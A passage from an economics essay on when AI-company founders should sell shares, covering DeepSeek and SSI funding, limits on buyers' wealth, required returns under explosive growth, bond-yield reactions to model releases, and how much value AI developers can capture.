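for the whole company. Take a company worth $32 billion whose founder values control at $4 billion. If the founder owns 20%, the bidder must offer $52 billion. If the founder owns 5%, it must offer $112 billion, because 95% of any premium goes to other people. So founders who sell most of their shares but keep the power to say no become harder to buy out, and special share classes can let them do exactly that.

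Influence can also be a reason to sell. A founder who keeps every share of a developer that can't afford chips controls a company with little influence. Selling shares gives up some control but can pay for computing power that makes the company stronger. For someone who wants to affect how AI develops, the better choice depends on how much computing power the sale would buy.

### DeepSeek and Safe Superintelligence

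Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, was for a long time the best example of an owner who didn't sell. He funded the company through his hedge fund, High-Flyer (China Money Network, *DeepSeek Nears $7.4 Billion Funding Round at $74 Billion Valuation*, 2026). That changed in June 2026, when DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan in its first outside funding round, at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) (Jiang, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, 2026). Liang put in about 20 billion yuan himself, so outsiders paid about 30 billion for only 7.5% of the company.

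Liang's purchase looks like a Leland and Pyle signal, since a founder who is also buying reassures other buyers. One of Jiang's sources said the purchase would also let Liang keep steering the company. The source added that Liang had told investors DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent, which warned them not to expect quick profits.

DeepSeek soon sold much more. Its October round was meant to help it keep up with Western rivals, and it raised the target twice (Gonzalez, 2026, *China’s AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*). Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) puts the final target at about 105.5 billion yuan, the company's new value at 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion) and the new investors' stake at 17.3%. Excluding the new money, the existing shares had gained about 27% since June. If DeepSeek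 has no other outside owners, outsiders now hold a little under a quarter of it.

Liang still seems to own most of the rest. Kommersant's *Состояние основателя DeepSeek выросло до $55 млрд* (2026) ("DeepSeek founder's fortune grows to $55 billion") values the company at a slightly lower $86 billion. On those figures his stake is at most about 64%, and less if the fortune includes much of his hedge fund.

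The change was probably due to cost. China Money Network says that DeepSeek planned to add about a gigawatt of computing capacity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and that it might list its shares in Shanghai in 2027. A rich founder could pay for a frontier developer in 2024, but by 2026 even Liang apparently couldn't, or didn't want to risk that much of his fortune.

Safe Superintelligence refused to sell control. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy to build safe AI that far exceeds human abilities. In April 2025 it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. Globes' *Ilya Sustkever's SSI declines Meta acquisition offer* cites a CNBC report that Meta tried to buy the company that year and was turned down. The price Meta offered isn't public. Sutskever didn't name Meta when he addressed the rumours, but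 he told staff and investors that the company was "focused on seeing our work through", according to CTech, an Israeli business news site. Meta then hired Gross, which shows that a bidder that can't buy control of a company can sometimes get part of what it wants by hiring one of the founders.

Sutskever continued to sell smaller stakes. In July 2026 SSI announced a "substantial" investment by the chip maker Nvidia, which it said it would use to increase its computing power tenfold within a year. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, notes that SSI still had no product or revenue. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the total SSI had raised at $7 billion and said that its first product might be close. Whether refusing Meta made SSI's owners richer will depend on that product. The founders of both companies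 held on to control more firmly than to shares, and sold shares when they wanted much more computing power.

### When buyers run out of money

An owner who holds on for long enough could find that nobody else can afford the shares. Suppose a company makes up 90% of the world's wealth, and its insiders own all of it and nothing else. Half the company is worth 45% of world wealth, but everyone else together owns only 10%, so they couldn't buy that half even if they gave up everything they owned.

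More generally, if the company makes up a fraction f of world wealth, outsiders can buy at most (1 − f)/f of it at full value.

| Company's share of world wealth | Value of half the company | Everything outsiders own | Most that outsiders could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 90% | All of it |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | All of it |
| 67% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| 90% | 45% | 10% | 11% |
| 99% | 49.5% | 1% | 1% |

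In practice buyers would reach the limit much sooner, because people need somewhere to live and won't put everything they own into one company. If they were willing to spend a fifth of their wealth on it, they could buy the whole company only while it was less than a sixth of world wealth. If it were 90% of world wealth, they could buy about 2% of it.

Credit doesn't help much, because the only lender rich enough to finance the purchase would be the company or its owners. An owner who lends buyers the money and is repaid from the shares' future profits has received nothing today. The owner could sell at a discount, but selling half the company for all of the outsiders' wealth would mean accepting 22% of what that half is worth, so most of the transaction would be a gift. The sale also wouldn't reduce the owner's risk much, because all other assets would be worth so little by comparison.

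Large sales at full value must therefore happen early. Today's AI developers are far from the limit. Forethought estimates the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. If we use that figure for everyone else's wealth, Anthropic's value at the end of its first day of trading, about $1.75 trillion, was less than 0.5% of the combined total. To reach 90%, it would have to be worth $3,600 trillion, about 2,000 times as much.

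An early seller has a different problem, because early buyers don't believe in such an outcome. Suppose Anthropic's entire $1.75 trillion valuation came from the chance that it will be worth $3,600 trillion in ten years. Buyers who required a return of 10% a year would then be putting that chance at about 1 in 800. A founder who put it at 1 in 100 would think the shares were worth eight times their price. The founder can sell now to buyers who doubt the forecast, or wait until buyers believe it and can no longer afford the shares. Buyers may reach that limit years before the company owns most of the world, because share prices rise on expectations.

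### Could one company outgrow the world?

The payment limit matters only if a company could get anywhere near that size. Forethought mainly examines whether a country could, and Davidson calls his conclusions tentative. His central idea is that once AI can do all work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, so that bigger economies grow faster. He uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

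where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k sets the speed of growth. The growth rate at any moment is k × Y, so it rises with the size of the economy. Suppose that one bloc of countries starts with 60 units of output and grows at 6% a year, while the rest of the world starts with 40 units and grows at 4%. After ten years the larger bloc produces 69% of world output, and after 16 years 93%. If both had grown at the same constant rate, it would have stayed at 60%.

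Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country would need to produce more than half of world output before it could stop trading without falling behind. Forethought considers that possible, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. Davidson is more worried about copying. Lagging countries can imitate technologies that the leader had to invent, and stopping them would take a large, coordinated effort that competing American companies have a strong incentive to undermine by selling abroad.

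A company would find this harder. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, and then more physical capital than everyone else combined before a rival caught up. Forethought generously assumes that the company starts with $1 trillion of capital and has nine months. To pass $400 trillion in that time, the capital would have to double every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. But Davidson estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double once AI matched human abilities. At that rate the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He called the company's success unlikely but surprisingly plausible, and later said it was more plausible than he had first thought, because the company might by then have AI far beyond the human level.

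One reply is that the company could grow through trade. It could sell useful products to everyone, spend the income on raw materials, labour and machines, and use those to build robots and factories that copy themselves. If it kept its best technology to itself, its customers would be funding a company that would overtake them, and once it had enough factories, it would hardly need their money.

Firms with scarce machinery could resist this. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips. It could demand a large share of the leading AI developer's profits, or wait six months and deal with the second-best developer. The leader might work around ASML by hiring its staff or buying from its suppliers, but rebuilding what ASML took years to build would take months, shrinking its lead. ASML's bargaining power therefore largely depends on how long the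 leader can stay ahead. If rivals would catch up within a year, firms like ASML could make developers compete for their machines and keep much of the gain, but if the lead would last several years, ASML would have no other developer to deal with.

On this evidence, a company worth 90% of the world is a remote possibility, but a founder who expects explosive growth can hardly dismiss it. The trade argument also tightens the limit on what buyers can pay, because outsiders can buy shares only while the company wants what they own. An AI developer wants dollars today to buy chips, but a company that made everything it needed would have little use for them.

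### Going public as wealth concentrates

A milder version of the payment limit could appear long before any company owned most of the world. According to Trammell, companies accept the costs of listing their shares because listing gives them access to much more capital, and the additional investors bid up the price and make the shares easier to sell. If a few people owned nearly all wealth, a company could raise what it needed from them privately, and few companies would pay to list in order to reach what Trammell calls "everyone else's nickels". Private companies already hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Trammell allows that AI might reverse the trend by making companies easier to value or small savings easier to pool.

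Two large listings in 2026 seem to point the other way. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June and Anthropic $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer, worth up to $16 billion, for small investors. Some of the remaining money will have come from funds that invest ordinary people's savings.

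The listings suggest that in 2026 the public still had enough money to make selling shares to them worthwhile, but they don't refute a prediction about a world in which machines do all the work and wealth is far more concentrated than it is now. The largest funding round of the year was also private. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, about 50% more than Anthropic raised in its record public sale. The small investors who bought Anthropic shares at $83 did so after its private valuation had already risen steeply.

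## What return investors would demand if growth became extreme

An Anthropic share that went from $83 to $1,000 in ten years would return 28% a year. An investor satisfied with 10% would welcome that, but people are satisfied with 10% when incomes grow by 2% or 3% a year. If AI made everyone's income grow by 30% a year, the same investor might turn down 28%.

### How the required return rises with growth

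People who buy shares give up consumption now to consume more later. Suppose an investor spends $100,000 this year and expects to spend $130,000 next year. With logarithmic utility, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what the investor already spends, so an extra dollar next year is worth 1/1.3, or 77%, of an extra dollar this year. The investor therefore needs $1.30 next year for every dollar given up now, and slightly more if they are impatient.

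More generally, let ρ be impatience, the rate at which people discount the future simply because it comes later, and let g be the growth of investors' consumption. Let γ measure how fast an extra dollar loses value as consumption rises, so that it is worth C^(−γ) to someone who consumes C. Logarithmic utility is the case γ = 1. If γ = 2, doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter.

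Giving up a dollar today costs the investor C^(−γ). A year later it brings in 1 + r dollars, each worth (C × (1 + g))^(−γ) / (1 + ρ) from today's point of view. The required return r makes the cost and the benefit equal:

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^γ

With continuous compounding this becomes

r = ρ + γg

which economists call the Ramsey rule. All these rates are real, meaning that they exclude inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, apply the rule to AI with ρ = 1% and γ = 1. They note that economists usually choose values equivalent to a γ between 0.5 and 5, which is a wide range.

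| Growth of consumption | Required return if γ = 1 | Required return if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% | 21% |
| 30% | 31% | 61% |

(With yearly compounding, the last figure would be 71%.)

If investors require an annual return of 31%, a guaranteed $1,000 in ten years is worth $67 to them today, and if they require 61%, it is worth less than $9. An investor who was sure of explosive growth could therefore refuse to pay $83 today for a share that was certain to reach $1,000 in ten years.

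This gives founders who believe in explosive growth a reason to sell that doubters lack. A buyer who expects ordinary growth might pay $83 for the share even if they doubt it will reach $1,000. A founder who is certain of success, but whose consumption will grow by 30% a year anyway, would value it at $67 and sell. The argument doesn't apply to founders who want to own as much of the future economy as possible, because their γ is close to zero.

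### Why faster growth can lower share prices

Suppose a share will pay a dividend D next year, and the dividend then grows at the rate g forever. Its price is the sum of all the dividends, each discounted at the required return:

P = D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

Each term is (1 + g)/(1 + r) times the one before it. If r is greater than g, the sum is

P = D / (r − g)

so the price is 1/(r − g) times next year's dividend. If dividends grow as fast as investors' consumption, the Ramsey rule makes r − g equal to ρ + (γ − 1)g.

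| Growth | Price as a multiple of the dividend, γ = 1 | Price as a multiple of the dividend, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 33 |
| 10% | 100 | 9 |
| 30% | 100 | 3 |

When γ is 1, growth has no effect on the multiple, because investors discount future dividends more heavily by exactly enough to offset their growth. When γ is 2, the heavier discounting outweighs the larger dividends. Everyone expects to be much richer soon and wants to sell shares to spend more now, but somebody has to own the shares, so the price falls until people are willing to hold them. If investors suddenly learned that growth was rising from 2% to 30%, share prices would fall by about 90%, and dividends would have to grow for nearly nine years to make up the loss.

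For γ below 1, the multiple rises with growth, and the formula soon stops working. With γ = 0.5 and ρ = 1%, the required return equals the growth rate at just 2% growth, which makes the price infinite. Whether extreme growth raises or lowers share prices therefore depends on γ, and economists haven't settled its value. Chow and colleagues prefer to study interest rates for this reason.

An AI developer's dividends can't outgrow the economy forever, because they would eventually exceed total output, but the company's share of all dividends could rise a great deal. If growth rose from 2% to 30% and γ were 2, an immediate increase in that share would have to be more than tenfold to raise the company's stock price. If the increase came five years later, it would have to be about 45-fold, because investors who are getting richer that quickly care little about money five years away. With γ = 1,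 any increase in the share would raise the price, and a five-year delay would reduce the gain by only about 5%.

### When growth is uncertain

Nobody knows that growth will be 30%, and uncertainty makes people save more in case things go badly. If V is the variance of growth, the return that investors require on a safe bond, under standard assumptions, is

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²V

With γ = 2, expected growth of 10% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the last term lowers the safe rate by 8 points, from 21% to 13%. Shares are riskier than bonds, so investors require an extra return, the equity premium, to hold them.

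*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates how much AI might change both. It starts from the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which rose from $155 billion in 2022 to a forecast $755 billion in 2026. In the paper's model, the scale of investment projected for 2027 makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold. The model assumes a 4% chance each year after 2030 of another jump of that size.

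If AI eventually made up the whole economy and investors had fairly ordinary aversion to risk, the safe rate in the model would rise from 3.6% to 4.2% and the equity premium from 0.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Investors would then require about 7.7% a year on shares, up from 4.0%. If AI stayed as small as in the moderate scenario, neither the safe rate nor the premium would change much. These returns are far below 31% because long-run growth in the model averages about 7% and could easily be lower. The model also keeps the price multiple constant by assuming the equivalent of γ = 1 for choices between consuming now and later.

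### Worlds in which money is useless

Some people who expect transformative AI think it might kill everyone. For an investor, a yearly chance of human extinction has the same effect as impatience, because savings are worthless if nobody is alive to spend them. A 2% yearly chance adds two percentage points to the required return. With γ = 1 and ρ = 1%, it cuts the price multiple from 100 to 33.

Money could also become useless in outcomes where people survive. A new regime might ignore existing property rights, or goods might become so plentiful that nobody needed to buy them. OpenAI has warned its investors that the role of money after transformative AI arrives is hard to predict. Shares pay nothing of value in any of these outcomes, so investors ignore such outcomes when they value shares. Miller, in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* (2012), argued that this would push a company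 building very powerful AI towards socially harmful choices, such as deliberately making its software incompatible with a framework for keeping AI friendly.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious plan has a 20% chance of making a company worth $1 trillion and otherwise bankrupts it. A reckless plan has a 21% chance of making it worth $1 trillion and otherwise kills everyone. The shares are worthless after bankruptcy or extinction, so the reckless plan gives them a higher expected payoff. The reckless plan looks even better when investors compare the shares with other assets. Bonds would also be worthless if everyone died, so an investor choosing between shares and bonds would consider only the outcome in which the company succeeds. Small shareholders don't want to die, but selling their shares wouldn't prevent it, and the share price doesn't include the value they place on their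 lives.

In a reply published with Miller's chapter, the economist Robin Hanson accepted the logic but called the assumptions extreme. Miller imagined one company building the entire system and remaking the world overnight, before anyone could react. Hanson also pointed out that most private companies have a controlling shareholder, who would probably consider outcomes that destroy the value of money. On that view, a founder who keeps control and cares about such outcomes corrects some of the distortion in the share price.

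### AI shares as insurance against losing a job

Under the Ramsey rule, the return investors demand depends on the growth of their own consumption, and that consumption could fall while the economy booms. An investor who expects AI to take their job may accept a low return on AI shares, because the shares would pay most when the investor most needed money.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models this with a small chance each year of an AI shock that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. With γ = 4, an extra dollar is then worth about three times as much to the household as before. Dividends on AI shares more than triple in the first such shock, while dividends on other shares rise by only 20%.

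| Yearly chance of the shock | Price multiple of AI shares | Price multiple of other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1%, with a one in five risk that the shock causes extinction | 20.5 | 12.0 |

The multiples in the third row imply that households expect about 7.3% a year from AI shares and 9.9% from other shares. They accept the lower return because AI shares provide the insurance. Extinction risk narrows the gap because the insurance has no value to households if they die.

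Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote the outline and the preface, and AI agents wrote nearly all of the rest. He warns that one proposition, about households blocking the development of AI, is wrong as written. That error doesn't affect the price multiples, which depend on a severe shock and a high γ. If the shock were milder and left the household better off, AI shares would provide no insurance.

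This model suggests that founders should sell AI shares to office workers who fear automation. A founder's fortune already rises with AI, so holding more AI shares adds to the founder's risk, while the worker should be willing to pay more for the same shares. In the model, listed AI shares trade at a premium because households can't buy the stakes that founders and early investors hold. If those owners sold widely, most of the premium would vanish, so the first sellers would get the best price.

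### Saving to own a share of AI labour

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, considers households that respond to the same threat by trying to become rich before AI arrives. In his model, AI one day replaces all human labour, and the wages go to whoever controls the AI. A household's share of AI labour is proportional to

(household's capital / average capital)^λ

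If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount of AI labour regardless of wealth. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital than another gets 10% more AI labour, and if λ is 2, it gets 21% more. Productivity growth rises from 1.8% to 30% a year when the AI arrives. Households are all alike, with logarithmic utility and the same beliefs about when the AI will arrive. Maresca took those beliefs from either the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra or Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts.

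| Importance of wealth | One-year interest rate (Cotra / Metaculus) | Thirty-year interest rate (Cotra / Metaculus) |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 3.1% / 3.1% | 7.2% / 5.7% |
| λ = 1 | 9.9% / 16.3% | 12.2% / 12.5% |
| λ = 4 | 10.9% / 18.5% | 13.3% / 15.4% |

With λ = 0, only the prospect of faster growth raises interest rates, and it hardly affects the one-year rate. With λ = 1, owning capital brings a claim on future AI labour, so households compete to own more of it. Lending money brings no such claim, so households lend only at a high interest rate, while accepting a much lower return on capital. Since they are all alike, they all save more and end up with the same shares of AI labour as before, so they would have been better off agreeing not to compete.

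If something like this is true of AI shares, it is a reason to hold them even at a low expected return, because an owner who sells gives up a place in the new economy as well as dividends. But the model probably exaggerates the effect. Its households start by saving around 80% of economic output, which Maresca himself calls extreme. The model also fixes the total amount of AI labour, so one household can gain only at another's expense. Erdil and Besiroglu's case for explosive growth assumes instead that investment can produce ever more AI workers. Latecomers could then buy AI labour created after the technology arrived, and being rich beforehand would matter less.

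### What interest rates reveal

If investors expected explosive growth or extinction soon, long-term real interest rates should already be high. When Chow and colleagues wrote in 2023, rates in rich countries were near 2%, about what the Ramsey rule gives for consumption growth of 1%. In a post that January, they had argued that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years. A founder who thought the markets were wrong could profit by borrowing at those rates for as long as possible.

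Chow and colleagues also tested whether real interest rates track growth. Earlier studies had usually estimated expected inflation from past inflation. Chow and colleagues instead used government bonds whose payments rise with inflation, and professional forecasts of inflation for 89 countries. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, high real rates over 10 to 20 years tended to come before fast growth over the same period. This is helpful evidence, but it covers only a few decades, and no country in that time grew at anything like 30% a year.

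Interest rates are much better at ruling out near-certainty than at measuring a modest chance. Suppose investors think that consumption will grow by either 2% or 30% a year over the next ten years, with ρ = 1% and γ = 1. The interest rate on a ten-year bond would be:

| Chance of 30% growth | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 9.3% |
| 90% | 21.7% |
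| 100% | 31.0% |

A bond is worth most to its owner if growth stays slow, so its price mainly reflects that case. A 10% chance of explosive growth adds only one percentage point to the interest rate, and changes in government borrowing or central bank policy could easily hide that increase. The rate also doesn't show whether investors expect a good outcome or a bad one. A 20% chance of extinction within the decade would put the rate at 5.2%, almost the same as a 20% chance of explosive growth would.

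Even near-certain growth might leave interest rates low if extra money stayed valuable to people as they grew richer. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen if AI kept creating new things worth buying, or if people cared only about how their consumption compared with their neighbours'.

Maresca has since shown that growth could push safe rates down. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of his newer model, in which growth rises from 2% to 11%, the safe interest rate falls to near zero, and the equity premium rises from 6% to over 20%. The gains go mostly to people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds see their wages lose value and so want to save more. If this model is right, a low interest rate isn't evidence against transformative AI, and investors could require a return of over 20% a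 year on shares while lending to the government at close to zero interest.

### Bond yields around the release of new models

Market reactions to AI news offer a different kind of test. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines yields on US government bonds, the returns buyers get at current prices, around major model releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. Yields fell around these dates, by over 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks later. In 2025, Andrews and Farboodi had also found that yields fell, using only releases from 2023 and 2024.

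Many other things move bond yields, so they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, random dates gave a result as extreme as the real one about 4% of the time when the window was 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13% of the time when it was 30. They then separated the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters had moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, and for those the figures were 0.7% with the 15-day window and 4% with the 30-day window. No single release produced the pattern, though leaving out certain groups of two or three made it statistically insignificant.

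Good news about AI seems to lower long-term interest rates, whereas the Ramsey rule suggests it should raise them if AI brings growth to everyone. A simplified model with γ = 2 implies that the average release lowered either investors' expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance they gave to an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited plenty, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these changes add up to 1.5 and 2.9 points, respectively. Andrews and Farboodi find such large changes surprising and take other explanations seriously.

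One of them is Maresca's, that the gains from AI growth will go to people other than the buyers of safe bonds. Another is that the gains will go to wealthy people who save most of them. In Caballero (2026), *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, optimism about AI raises interest rates while the new capital is being installed, but rates end up lower once it is in place.

In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) propose that faster growth makes US government debt safer, because tax revenue rises much more than spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt. If safety were the main reason, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in it.

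Comparing ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds that mature on the same date tests one explanation directly. If only the chance that money becomes useless had changed, both would have gained or lost value in the same proportion, because both would be worthless if money were. This applies Miller's point about share prices to bonds. Ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-linked ones, though the change was only marginally significant, so fading fear of extinction is probably not the full explanation.

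The return investors demand may also depend on who will own the technology. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) compares releases of closed models, which developers keep to themselves, with releases of open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, yields fall around closed releases and rise around open ones. This would fit Maresca's explanation if investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, though there have been few major releases of either kind.

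The evidence suggests that bond investors treat AI progress as important for the whole economy, but it doesn't show that they expect explosive growth. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

Share prices are even weaker evidence of how likely investors think such growth is. Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting reaction to model releases in the S&P 500 index of large American companies or in the shares of the chip maker Nvidia. Investors might have learned nothing new about future profits, or they might have expected higher profits and discounted them more heavily. Anthropic's offer price is ambiguous in the same way. If the shares will be worth either $1,000 or nothing in ten years, a price of $83 implies a 22%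 chance of success for buyers who require a return of 10% a year and a 51% chance for buyers who require 20%. Buyers who require 31% would not pay $83 even if success were certain.

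## How much of AI's value its developers could keep

The price of an AI share depends on the return investors require and on how much of AI's value the company keeps as profit. Suppose a firm pays $100,000 a year for bookkeeping and switches to an AI that costs its developer $4,000 a year to run. The switch creates $96,000 of value a year. If the developer charges $5,000, it keeps $1,000 and the firm keeps $95,000, though if competition forces the firm to cut prices, some of its share will go to its customers. Value capture, the share of a technology's economic benefit that its developer keeps as profit, is about 1% in this example.

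### What innovators have usually kept

In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) concluded that American innovators kept only a tiny fraction of the benefits of their innovations. In the 2004 version of the study, he estimated that fraction at about 2.2% for 1948 to 2001. Innovators kept about 7% of the benefit at first, and that share shrank by about 20% a year as other firms caught up.

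A simple formula shows how these numbers fit together. If an innovation brings the same benefit every year forever, the innovator's share starts at a and shrinks at the rate δ, and r is the discount rate, then the innovator keeps

a × r / (r + δ)

of the innovation's total value. With a = 7%, δ = 20% and r = 9%, this comes to 2.2%. The other rows of the table show what a more fortunate innovator would keep at the same discount rate.

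| Share kept at first | Time for the share to halve | Share of total value kept |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 3.5 years | 2.2% |
| 7% | 14 years | 4.5% |
| 30% | 14 years | 19% |
| 30% | 3.5 years | 9% |
| 30% | 8 months | 2.5% |

If rivals quickly eroded an AI developer's near-monopoly, the developer would keep a hardly larger share of the value it created than Nordhaus's average innovator. But his figure averages innovations across a whole economy, from slightly better packaging to the transistor, so it is a starting point for thinking about AI rather than a forecast.

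*Profiting From Technological Innovation* (Teece, 1986) explains why some innovators do much worse than others. When a technology is easy to imitate, the profits may go to the owners of complementary assets, which are the other things a seller needs, such as factories, distribution and repair services. A revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, gives the example of EMI, the British records and electronics company that invented the CAT scanner. EMI began selling scanners in the United States in 1973, lost its lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. Bargaining power depends on how specialized the asset is. Many factories can make running shoes, so a shoe designer can choose among them, but an innovator that needs one particular asset has to pay what its owner asks.

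AI developers can keep a finished model secret, but the methods for building one spread faster. Developers also depend on chips, data centres and other companies' sales channels. According to Peterson, 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through cloud companies' marketplaces, and about 16% of those sales went to fees.

### The revenue that today's valuations need

Share prices rose along with revenue in 2025 and 2026. According to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026), investors sent OpenAI the $11 billion in early November, and its net revenue had reached $50 billion a year by the end of September. Based on the figures in *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (MarketWatch, 2026), Anthropic's revenue for the quarter ending in September was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Peterson collected the earlier figures in the table.

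| | Valuation | Revenue at a yearly rate | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $183 billion | over $5 billion | under 37 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $965 billion | over $47 billion | under 21 |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | $1,500 billion | $68 billion | 22 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $852 billion | $24 billion | 36 |
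| OpenAI, November 2026 | $1,250 billion | $50 billion | 25 |

The two companies' ratios aren't strictly comparable. Anthropic counts the full price of its marketplace sales as revenue and treats the fees as a cost, while OpenAI's $50 billion is a net figure. Only a month earlier, *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026) put OpenAI's revenue near $70 billion, and accounting differences may explain part of the gap.

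Peterson works backwards from the valuations of March and May to the revenue that would justify them ten years later. His main equation is

P = Σ Rₜ × mₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ + R₁₀ × m₁₀ × (1 + g) / ((r − g) × (1 + r)¹⁰)

where the sum runs from year 1 to year 10. P is the valuation, Rₜ is revenue in year t, and mₜ is the cash margin, the part of revenue left after all costs, taxes and investment. As before, r is the discount rate, and g is growth after year ten. The sum gives today's value of the first ten years of cash, and the last term gives today's value of all the cash after that.

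Revenue starts at $24 billion for OpenAI and $47 billion for Anthropic, and grows by a constant percentage each year through year ten, then by 2% a year. Margins start at −10% and rise steadily. The remaining choices are the discount rate and the companies' eventual margin.

| Discount rate | Eventual cash margin | OpenAI's revenue in year ten | Anthropic's revenue in year ten | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
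| 15% | 25% | $1.32 trillion | $1.47 trillion | $2.79 trillion |
| 15% | 40% | $0.80 trillion | $0.88 trillion | $1.68 trillion |
| 10% | 25% | $0.57 trillion | $0.64 trillion | $1.21 trillion |
| 10% | 40% | $0.35 trillion | $0.39 trillion | $0.73 trillion |

In the first row, OpenAI's revenue has to grow by 49% a year for ten years. In the last, 31% is enough.

The discount rate matters more than the margin. Suppose a company earns $1 of cash in year ten, and its cash then grows by 2% a year. Everything it earns after year ten is worth $1.94 today at a discount rate of 15%, but $4.92, about 2.5 times as much, at 10%. Raising the margin from 25% to 40% gives only 1.6 times as much cash from the same revenue. An investor who expected explosive growth might require a return much higher than 15%, and would then need even higher revenue than the first row shows.

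About three quarters of the value in the first row comes from cash the companies earn after year ten. OpenAI loses money in the first two years and remains fairly small for most of the decade, but by year ten it earns $330 billion a year. Its cash from the later years is worth about $640 billion today, compared with about $210 billion for the first decade. Under the most favorable assumptions, the later years account for about 80% of the value.

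The valuations depend mostly on whether the companies can hold off competitors from the late 2030s onwards. If cash from those years were worth half as much, perhaps because rivals had caught up, the combined revenue requirement would rise from $2.79 trillion to $4.56 trillion. Early losses matter less. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI expected to use up $278 billion of cash between 2026 and 2030, and including that raises OpenAI's requirement from $1.32 trillion to $1.63 trillion.

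All these figures predate the autumn's higher valuations. With November's valuations and revenues, the same equation requires combined revenue of about $4.2 trillion in year ten, or about $1.1 trillion under the most favorable assumptions.

The research firm Gartner expected the world to spend about $1 trillion on AI software and services in 2026. Peterson calculates that if this spending grew to $5 trillion by 2036, OpenAI and Anthropic would need 56% of it to justify their spring valuations, or 15% under the most favorable assumptions. Even with 200 million paying consumers and 100 million business users, OpenAI would earn about $53 billion a year from subscriptions, 4% of the $1.32 trillion it would need. Most of the rest would have to come from businesses that pay for AI according to how much work it does.

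### Could general AI become a commodity?

Cash margins of 25% or 40% are only possible if customers can't get much the same thing elsewhere for less. They may eventually be able to, because a general AI is supposed to be good at every task, which leaves developers little room to specialise, and developers use similar chips and training data. Once AI does most AI research, each developer's systems will be looking for the same improvements, and developers may end up with software that works about equally well. Customers would then choose the cheapest, and the price would fall towards the cost of running it, even if AI were as essential as wheat, which makes few of its growers rich.

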